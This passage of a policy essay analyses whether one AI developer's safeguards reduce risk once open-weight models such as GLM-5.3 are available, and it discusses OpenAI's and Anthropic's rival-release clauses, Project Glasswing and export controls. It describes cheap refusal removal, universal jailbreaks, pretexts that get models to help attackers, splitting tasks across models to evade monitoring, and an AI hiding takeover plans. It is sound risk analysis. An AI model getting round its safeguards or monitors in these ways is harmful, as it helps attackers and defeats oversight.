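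Hosting platforms have more practical power. Sites such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope could check who downloads a dangerous model, or take down copies with the refusals removed. Tse and colleagues count such checks among the main controls left after release, but they also report that people often upload modified versions without the original model's restrictions. A platform would have to recognise those versions. Researchers can sometimes trace a copy to its source by marks hidden in the weights, but people can remove the marks with some effort.

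These measures add inconvenience, which may discourage casual misuse. They would work better if platforms checked downloaders from the first day, since every unrestricted download creates another possible source of copies. But doing this for all strong models would come close to the vetted access that closed developers already offer.

### How far the premise holds

In cybersecurity, almost no safeguard survives the release of weights. Attackers can remove refusals at little cost, nobody has shown that filtering training data can remove hacking skill without ruining a model for programming, and automated training can restore the skill by having the model practise. Staged release can give defenders a head start, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. The most a developer can do to the weights themselves is choose not to train for exploitation, as Moonshot says it did, and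 hope that restoring the skill costs more than attackers will pay.

The premise is less secure in biology. It holds for the strong open-weight models that evaluators have tested so far, including gpt-oss, but *Deep Ignorance* is a counterexample at small scale, because its filter withstood far more hostile training than any refusal has. If the result holds for models a hundred times larger, a developer could publish a generally capable model that gives novices much less help with biological weapons, even after modification. The model would still be vulnerable to people who can supply the missing material themselves.

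A developer could test whether data filtering survives the release of weights by training two large models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, and then paying a skilled team to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered one. Even if the team failed, the result would apply only to models trained that way. People could still download the unfiltered models that other developers have already published.

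## How developers' safety frameworks treat rivals' releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival passes one of OpenAI's capability thresholds without comparable protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company go ahead with a model partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway, if it explains this and gets extra approval.

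| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal risk |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; if marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve |
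| What the company must publish | An acknowledgement of the change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | A comparison with competitors, its effect on the risk assessment, the benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic has done to press for regulation |
| Open-weight releases | Not mentioned, but the wording covers them | Not mentioned, but the wording covers them |

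### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has crossed the threshold without comparable safeguards. It can lower its requirements only in that capability area, so a rival's hacking model wouldn't justify weaker protection against biological misuse. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

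The last condition is useful if the rival runs a closed service, but it means very little if the rival has published its weights, because almost any working classifier is more protective than refusals that people can remove for a few thousand dollars. The decision then depends on OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can decide without the group.

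A rival's release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires, but not the capability level at which it requires them. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so other companies' later releases don't affect whether its next model counts as High. OpenAI thus applies the fixed baseline discussed earlier to the classification of models but not to their safeguards. The 2021 date also appears in OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track, one of which is that the risk must be "net new". OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with partly inspiring those criteria.

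When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. Only the separate clause on marginal risk requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards for a new model because rivals' models are already available, without declaring that it had lowered its standard.

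### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes new rules for monitoring, alignment and security during training but doesn't mention the clause on rivals.

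The 2025 framework anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, but GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached it before the update was made. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new safety cases. No published revision appears to have changed the clause, so the April 2025 wording is still the best guide to what OpenAI allows itself to do.

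OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Under this framework, the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. That rule has no exception for rivals' releases. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so this document limits the clause only if regulators are willing to question that decision.

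### How Anthropic's exception grew

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the history of an exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

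This exception was in a footnote, while the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took that as a promise to pause if necessary, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

The third version, in February 2026, dropped the implied promise and divided the policy in two. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic will maintain or improve its protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers and security for the weights. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons, it will apply protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months.

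Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry. It says every frontier developer whose models reach the novel-weapons threshold should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require protection against well-resourced attackers, and says it can't commit to meeting the recommendations alone. An open-weight developer could hardly meet them for a model above the threshold, since attackers could download the weights.

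According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Under its safety framework, if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. An open-weight developer close behind Anthropic could therefore shorten the delay even if nobody had misused its model.

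### Whether GLM-5.3 would count

GLM-5.3 probably meets OpenAI's trigger in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3's record on whole attacks is mixed, but its working Firefox exploits are strong evidence for the second ability. OpenAI could still object that nobody has reported the model both finding and exploiting a new flaw in a hardened product.

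The lack of comparable safeguards is easier to establish, because hardly any of Z.ai's protections hold for a downloaded copy.

Meeting the trigger wouldn't entitle OpenAI to relax the protections on Astra. GLM-5.3 is High at most, and Astra is Critical, so attackers can't get Astra's abilities by downloading GLM-5.3. The trigger itself doesn't require the rival's model to be as capable as the one whose safeguards OpenAI wants to change. Only the condition about overall risk prevents OpenAI from citing a weaker model. The clause would be safer if it required a match in capability.

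In biology, OpenAI would struggle to show that any open-weight model meets the trigger. As a precaution, it treated its own ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, but it needs rigorous confirmation before it can cite a rival's model as a reason to weaken its safeguards. This difference is sensible because, when the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has to protect its own model and can't assume that attackers already have an equivalent.

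The current version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber operations, so GLM-5.3's hacking ability does not cross one. Earlier versions kept cyber capability under assessment but did not make it a formal category. GLM-5.3 could still contribute to a finding that AI poses a high risk across the industry, which is the first part of Anthropic's trigger. The second part depends on Anthropic's own reasoning about whether to go ahead, so a rival's release alone cannot meet it.

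Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its provision. OpenAI could have done so when it classified Astra as Critical, within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but it announced stronger safeguards instead. Anthropic's July 2026 policy describes a situation in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, and says it "has not yet arisen". The argument has still influenced decisions outside these provisions, as when OpenAI cited existing open models to support releasing gpt-oss.

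### The case for making exceptions

Anthropic's main argument for its revised policy is that if one developer stops to build better protections and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow AI development without regulation.

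The argument applies to both slowing development and maintaining safeguards, but it is stronger for slowing development. A company that stops training may lose its position entirely, whereas one that keeps its classifiers pays for computing power and annoys some customers but can still release better models. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had implemented its current biological protections alone and at reasonable cost. It was more worried about later requirements, citing the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

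Safeguards have drawbacks too. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring of training and internal use adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A strict safeguard can also block defenders' legitimate work, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a company may do some good by relaxing a rule that mainly obstructs defenders. OpenAI's clause allows this, unlike a rule that ignored other models.

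Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real. They first reacted negatively to Anthropic's revision but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also point out that the old exception gave a company that wanted to use it an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even if the model added a lot.

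### How standards could fall together

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The main danger is that each developer can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a third developer publishes an equally capable model whose safeguards people can remove. A decides that blocking 90% is enough because attackers already have the open model, and B settles on 80% for the same reason. Both are still more protective than the open model, and both can say that they have added little to the total risk.

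Some attackers might have been unable to run the open model, or unaware of it, and they now have two easier services to try. The weaker standard may also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. OpenAI notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one model to the next. If A's next model is far ahead of the open one, A will need the stronger classifiers again, but it may have stopped maintaining them, and its customers may have got used to fewer refusals.

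OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the other developer to avoid a race to the bottom. But this condition compares OpenAI only with the developer that triggered the clause, so it doesn't stop two closed companies from both lowering their safeguards towards the level of the same unprotected open model.

Developers copy one another's standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one. They worry that some of these companies will now use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new reporting. This influence also gives a developer a reason to keep strong safeguards even when they prevent little misuse directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes one way the influence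 works. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though he is describing his own company's influence.

Anthropic has since acted alone on a larger scale. On November 30, nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had clarified in April that it remained free to take such steps (Anthropic, 2026). The pause shows that a leading developer can still choose restraint, but because Anthropic can reverse it at any time, competitors have less reason to match it than they would a commitment they could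 rely on.

### Common limits as a reply

If the same rules bound every developer, none could use rivals' weaker rules as an excuse. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and that it would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards in the meantime. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives.

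On November 30, the day of Anthropic's pause, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, The Next Web reported. Developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next step.

An agreement among American closed developers would stop them from citing one another's releases, but each could still cite GLM-5.3 or its successor. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Such coordination could eventually bring the main open-weight developers into the agreement. Until then, the closed companies could agree to judge their safeguards against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI already does for its biological thresholds. They would then have to keep paying for protections that some attackers can avoid by downloading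 another model.

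## Whether one developer's safeguards still reduce overall risk

A closed developer's safeguards reduce overall risk only if the people they stop end up with less useful help. Premise 4 of the argument is that those people will turn to an open-weight model, so the value of the safeguards depends on how many of them do and how much less useful that model is to them.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 people a year attempt some attack. One would succeed without AI, four with an open-weight model, and six with a closed model that had no safeguards. The closed developer's safeguards stop 90 of the 100 from misusing its model, and everyone uses the most helpful model they can get.

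If there is no open-weight model, the ten people who get past the safeguards each have a 6% chance of success and the other 90 have a 1% chance. That comes to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 successful attacks a year instead of six, so the safeguards prevent 4.5. If there is an open-weight model, the blocked 90 have a 4% chance, the total is 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2, and the safeguards prevent 1.8. In general:

attacks prevented = people blocked × (chance with the unguarded closed model − chance with whatever they use instead)

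| What blocked attackers use instead | Attacks prevented in a year |
|---|---|
| No model | 4.5 |
| The open-weight model, which arrives halfway through the year | 3.15 |
| The open-weight model, all year | 1.8 |
| An open-weight model as good as the closed one | 0 |
| An open-weight model as good as the closed one, which only half of them take up | 2.25 |

The open-weight model also makes further spending on safeguards less worthwhile. Blocking 99 people instead of 90 would prevent 0.45 more attacks a year without the open-weight model, but only 0.18 more with it.

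The safeguards prevent some attacks unless every blocked attacker switches to the open-weight model and loses nothing by switching. If half of the blocked attackers carry on without AI instead, the safeguards prevent 2.25 attacks a year, even though the open-weight model is as capable as the closed one.

### What attackers lose by switching

Large models need expensive hardware. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that assessing the risk of an open-weight Mythos requires knowing what it takes to build and deploy a model of that scale. Two months later, the security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, estimated that eight Nvidia H200 processors would be enough to run GLM-5.2 privately. If each processor rents for $4 an hour, that would cost about $770 a day, which would put off a hobbyist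 but not a ransomware gang. Saxe also expects criminals to sell one another access to such models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords, in which case most attackers would not need their own hardware.

Attackers may not need the black market either. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The team reached the model through ordinary online services, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. The team had presented the work as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

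A lack of skill is harder to overcome than a lack of hardware. Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues had first spent over $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. A new attacker would probably pay something between those figures. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that attackers weren't yet skilled enough with AI to do what they hoped to do. But an unskilled attacker would also struggle with an unguarded closed model, so a shortage of skill makes the safeguards more valuable only if the closed model is easier to use, for example because it needs less setup or corrects more of its own mistakes.

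Safeguards that block attackers from a closed model hinder them most in the most difficult attacks. GLM-5.3 never succeeded in attacking Chrome, though Ament and colleagues spent about as much on that as on attacking Firefox. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. Still, GPT-6 Astra has found unknown flaws in a major browser and built a working attack from them, so on present evidence its safeguards deny attackers a capability they can't get from a model they can download. The same is probably true of long intrusions into company networks, where GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in October.

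It is harder to establish which models attackers have actually chosen. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports from 2025, one about criminals who used Claude for extortion and one about an espionage campaign. Those attackers used a service where Anthropic could monitor them, although they could have downloaded DeepSeek's models for free. Attackers were evidently still far from fully replacing closed models with open-weight ones, which were much worse at long tasks at that time.

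By June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, Axios reported. A simple pretext, such as wanting to protect one's own company, was sometimes enough. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, pointed out that criminals who had been buying jailbreaks and stolen keys to closed services could now build their own tools from the model. The forum posts show interest, but not how many people switched. Records of known attacks are also skewed toward closed models, because only closed developers have logs in which to find misuse.

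The privacy of a downloaded copy is itself a reason to switch. Even an attacker who gets past a closed model's refusals leaves a record of methods, goals and targets for investigators to find, and Saxe thinks this has held attackers back. As long as the closed model is more capable, attackers have to choose between its greater ability and the privacy of an open-weight model. In the example, those who choose privacy have a 4% chance of success instead of 6%, so monitoring can reduce risk even when no classifier stops anyone. This benefit of monitoring also disappears once the open-weight model is equally good.

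Attackers can combine models, giving an open-weight model the steps that a closed one would refuse and using the closed model for harmless-looking parts of the work, such as explaining a piece of code. If combining models raised the blocked attackers' chance of success from 4% to 5%, the safeguards would prevent 0.9 attacks a year instead of 1.8. Good supporting software might also compensate for a weaker model. In May, Lawfare described "Finding Zero-Days With Any Model", a post for which Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, combined older commercial and open-weight models with software that coordinated their work. A closed developer can look for suspicious patterns across many innocent requests, but this is much harder than recognising a single dangerous request.

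A blocked attacker can also try a different closed service. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many kinds of forbidden request) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses, but until they do, the strictest company's safeguards reduce overall risk by less, whether or not anyone has released an open-weight model.

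### What defenders did with the time

Safeguards can have a lasting effect if defenders use the lag to repair what attackers would exploit. In cybersecurity, defenders have roughly half a year, by AISI's and Barry's estimates. Suppose that repairs made in that time lower the open-weight model's success rate in the example from 4% to 3%. The 90 blocked attackers then succeed 2.7 times a year instead of 3.6, and the benefit continues for as long as the repairs matter. But the developer also has to give defenders the capability early, or they will learn what needs repairing at the same time as everyone else.

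Anthropic attempted this with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and in June it extended the programme to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 nearly five months after the programme began.

By May 22, the partners had found roughly 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

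Open-source software differed because its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. By May 22, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, some of them unchecked, and the maintainers had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

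Those figures came only six weeks into the programme, but repairs were still far behind at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings of all severities nearly five months into the programme. Anthropic had entered 2,736 of them in its public ledger and marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421 as patched. On either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the findings by about the time GLM-5.3 became publicly available to download.

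This doesn't mean that 98% of the danger remained, because some findings weren't security flaws at all and Claude often rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among the flaws in the ledger that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, accepts that AI is very useful for finding them. But his figures show that the number of findings is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became.

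The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The industry's usual 90-day wait is a good reason to keep the flaws themselves secret, but it doesn't explain why the ledger and the dashboard disagree. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right, CAISI found Mythos Preview well ahead of its rivals at exploiting them, so defenders had reason to finish their repairs before attackers had anything similar.

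Glasswing therefore probably did much more for its partners' own products than for open-source code. People who own their code can fix it themselves. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for fixing flaws, its business customers patched over 2,100 of them using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Volunteers who already had more reports than they could read wouldn't have been helped by more time with Mythos Preview.

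After a maintainer publishes a fix in a program's code, users remain exposed until they receive it. Ament and colleagues call this delay the "patch gap", and GLM-5.3 exploited it in every Firefox version released between September 17 and October 26. The model had 48 hours for each version and took as few as 12. The web page it built could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox.

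The attacks on the newest versions also used a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Firefox and Chrome now both issue weekly updates, but an attacker who needs less than two days still has time to act before the next one. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster.

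Their result also makes the timing of Glasswing's repairs more important. When Mozilla published fixes in May, users could install them before any open-weight model was known to be able to turn such fixes into complete attacks. By September, GLM-5.3 could use each new fix as a guide to building an attack. Defenders who rush out thousands of fixes after a capable open-weight model is released are therefore also giving attackers hints about how to exploit systems that haven't been updated.

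This kind of preparation is harder in biology, where weaknesses can't be fixed with a software update. Better screening of DNA orders would make some attacks harder, and vaccines would limit the harm, but both are likely to take longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. A closed developer's biological safeguards would then reduce risk mainly by preventing misuse during those months, and much less by giving others time to prepare.

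### The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already tried limiting one supplier. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released, because the Trump administration had imposed export controls on them. According to Techdirt, the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted it to a jailbreak. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes the action as prohibiting foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. If so, Anthropic may have shut out everyone because it couldn't quickly identify its foreign users.

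Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which people in any country could download. CAISI (2026) rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, so it was no replacement for a Mythos-class model. The restriction therefore still reduced the capability available to an attacker who had been counting on a jailbroken Fable 5.

A rival American model was a closer substitute. Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and more permissive, and it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The White House had also been selective in the spring, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos but made no such objection to GPT-5.5, Lawfare reported, even though GPT-5.5 was widely available and AISI had found that it might be better at cybersecurity.

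Defenders lost access to Anthropic's models along with everyone else. One open-source security researcher, who used frontier models to anticipate how attacks were likely to develop, told Axios that such restrictions could leave defenders with fewer ways to do so. An attacker willing to use stolen accounts or unguarded models has more options than a hospital security team that follows the rules. The restriction therefore mostly hurt legitimate users, and it reduced risk only to the extent that Anthropic's models were better than the best alternative an attacker could get.

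This episode can't show how large that benefit was. There appear to be no figures on attacks before and after the order, and the order didn't keep Anthropic's best models off the market for long, since the company was offering Fable 5.1 to the public by September. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, criticised the government for looking only at what one model could do and ignoring risk across the ecosystem. It suggested widening access in stages, from Glasswing partners to all security teams and eventually to the public, as people secured the most important software. The restrictions on a model would then depend on the state of the world's defences, which somebody would have to measure.

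Another article in Lawfare went further and called keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems. This is good advice for the long run, but the article treats the timing of such models' arrival as unimportant. The timing probably mattered to the partners who repaired their products before August.

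### Whether open models help defenders more

Some people think open-weight models reduce overall risk because defenders can use them too. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the capability gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of tools available to attackers. The company's own use of GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in supports this. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current approach to restricting access excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run.

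Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. Delangue is right that a patch protects everyone who installs it, however many people attack. But someone has to write the patch and users have to install it, and Glasswing showed that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

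In the example, with safeguards on the closed model, the arrival of the open-weight model raises the number of successful attacks from 1.5 to 4.2 a year. To return to 1.5, defenders would have to use the open-weight model to cut every attacker's chance of success by nearly two-thirds. They could conceivably do this in software over several years, if models write and test repairs in addition to finding flaws. It would be very difficult in the first months, when attackers can already use the model but maintainers are still working through reports of flaws.

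Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer vetted security teams access with fewer refusals, which can give those teams much of this help. The case for open weights is stronger for defenders those companies would never get round to vetting, or who can't send confidential evidence from a break-in to someone else's servers. Ament and colleagues' experiment is some of the best evidence of what attackers can do with an open-weight model, but they decline to say how such models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Nobody else has published a good estimate either.

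### The dispute over GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Saxe thought the emergency had begun with GLM-5.2. He argued that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so the danger lay in a private agent that could help with many tasks at once. It could manage break-ins while its owner was away, write malware, find unknown flaws, and keep up long fraudulent relationships with victims. He repeated reports that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI's tests contradicted them for exploit development. The discrepancy matters less to his argument because he dated the important change to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and GLM-5.2 had caught up with that model.

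He also thought it absurd to deny Mythos to defenders. He worried much less about a model that runs on its developer's servers, where teams look for misuse around the clock, than about one that anybody could run in a warehouse. He wants as many defenders as possible to have the best models, even if attackers sometimes reach them too. That would mean looser safeguards on closed models, on the assumption that monitoring still discourages attackers and that defenders put the models to good use.

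OpenAI and Anthropic raised the alarm over GLM-5.3. On August 17, Greg Brockman linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that such models would probably accelerate the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploit in July. But GLM-5.3 can complete exploits, so Kimi K3's failure doesn't show that the alarm over GLM-5.3 is excessive.

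Anthropic started Glasswing because it expected Mythos Preview's abilities to spread and wanted defenders to have a head start. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". In Anthropic's view, safeguards on Claude are still worthwhile but can no longer stop a determined attacker from getting roughly what Mythos Preview offered in April.

Nathan Lambert drew the opposite conclusion from GLM-5.3. In his October 6 post, he inferred from the lack of known attacks that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He said that those who feared open-weight models had made a testable prediction, and that it was on course to fail.

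The problem with this inference is that the world was better prepared in late August than in April. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the other partners had spent nearly five months repairing their products with Mythos Preview. If those repairs mattered, a calm September is little evidence of what would have happened without them. But maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software, so plenty of targets remained. The calm is decent evidence against an immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence that an April release would have done little harm.

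By October 30 Lambert still largely stood by the post but had become "nervous" about it, and he pointed out that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. Looking back, he found some of what people had said in April exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. He thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in predicting chaos from a flood of zero-days. Lambert was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software.

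He also used Epoch AI's Firefox attack to explain why he wasn't more alarmed. An attacker with a working exploit still has to set up a website and get people to visit it, and could fail at each step. The distinction between an exploit and a crime is fair, but criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, so that step is one of the easier ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a different reason for calm, arguing that society can respond to criminal hacking with open-weight models as it happens, even if the damage runs to billions of dollars, whereas a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would avoid alerting anyone until it was ready. Waiting to see is reasonable when harms are small, numerous and leave time to react, but not for an engineered pandemic. The modest harm from GLM-5.3 so far therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about open-weight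 models that are good at biology.

### What is known about the October wave

The wave of disclosures known as Black October should have helped settle the dispute. According to Lambert, it included the PHP2Shell flaws and others in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. As he was writing, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. He considers cryptocurrency thefts weak evidence of new dangers, since thieves have been robbing exchanges for years.

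Lambert doesn't say which models, if any, people used to find these flaws. The wave came about eight weeks after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which is consistent with open-weight models having caused it. But GPT-6 Astra had been out for about seven weeks by then, and both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, were giving defenders early access to closed models. Under the industry's 90-day disclosure custom, somebody could also have found a flaw in late July, before GLM-5.3 existed outside Z.ai, and published it in late October.

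If defenders found most of the flaws with closed models, the wave is noisy evidence that early access works. If attackers found them with open-weight models, the safeguards on Claude and GPT made little difference to those attackers. If attackers used closed models despite the safeguards, that would be evidence that the safeguards were failing to prevent misuse, regardless of what anyone else had released. A record of who found each flaw, when, and with which model would help distinguish these cases. Investigators could get some of this information from closed developers' logs, but if an attacker ran a model on their own computer, investigators would have to rely on any traces the attacker left.

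## What one developer's inability finding says about overall risk

A closed developer's safeguards reduce overall risk less once attackers can get similar help from another model, and its inability findings can lose their value in the same way. People use a finding that one model can't do something dangerous to answer several different questions:

- Is this model dangerous?
- Is any model that attackers can already use dangerous?
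- Will the next models be dangerous?

Testing one model gives direct evidence only about whether that model is dangerous. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the few specialists who can design novel biological weapons. Because these were among the strongest models in the world, the finding was good evidence that no other general-purpose model on the market could replace them either. It was much weaker evidence about later models, and by early December Anthropic was selling a stronger one.

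### Why the tested model's rank matters

Suppose evaluators could score every model's skill at a dangerous task on one scale, and a model needs 100 points to do the task. If the strongest model scores 80, no model can do it. If a mid-ranking model scores 60, stronger models might score 70 or 130, so some may be able to do it. Weaker models can't, but attackers have little reason to use those.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed none of ExploitBench's exploits, while the most capable closed models completed about 20. Anyone who concluded from Kimi K3's failure that AI couldn't do this would have been badly wrong. But when GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, that was good evidence that the stronger closed models could do the same without their safeguards.

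The strongest model has to be tested with its safeguards off. Otherwise it may score low only because it refused, and a weaker open-weight model that doesn't refuse could be more useful to an attacker. The model also has to be the strongest at the specific task being tested. AISI warned that its comparison of open-weight and closed models covered only hacking and didn't support conclusions about other capabilities.

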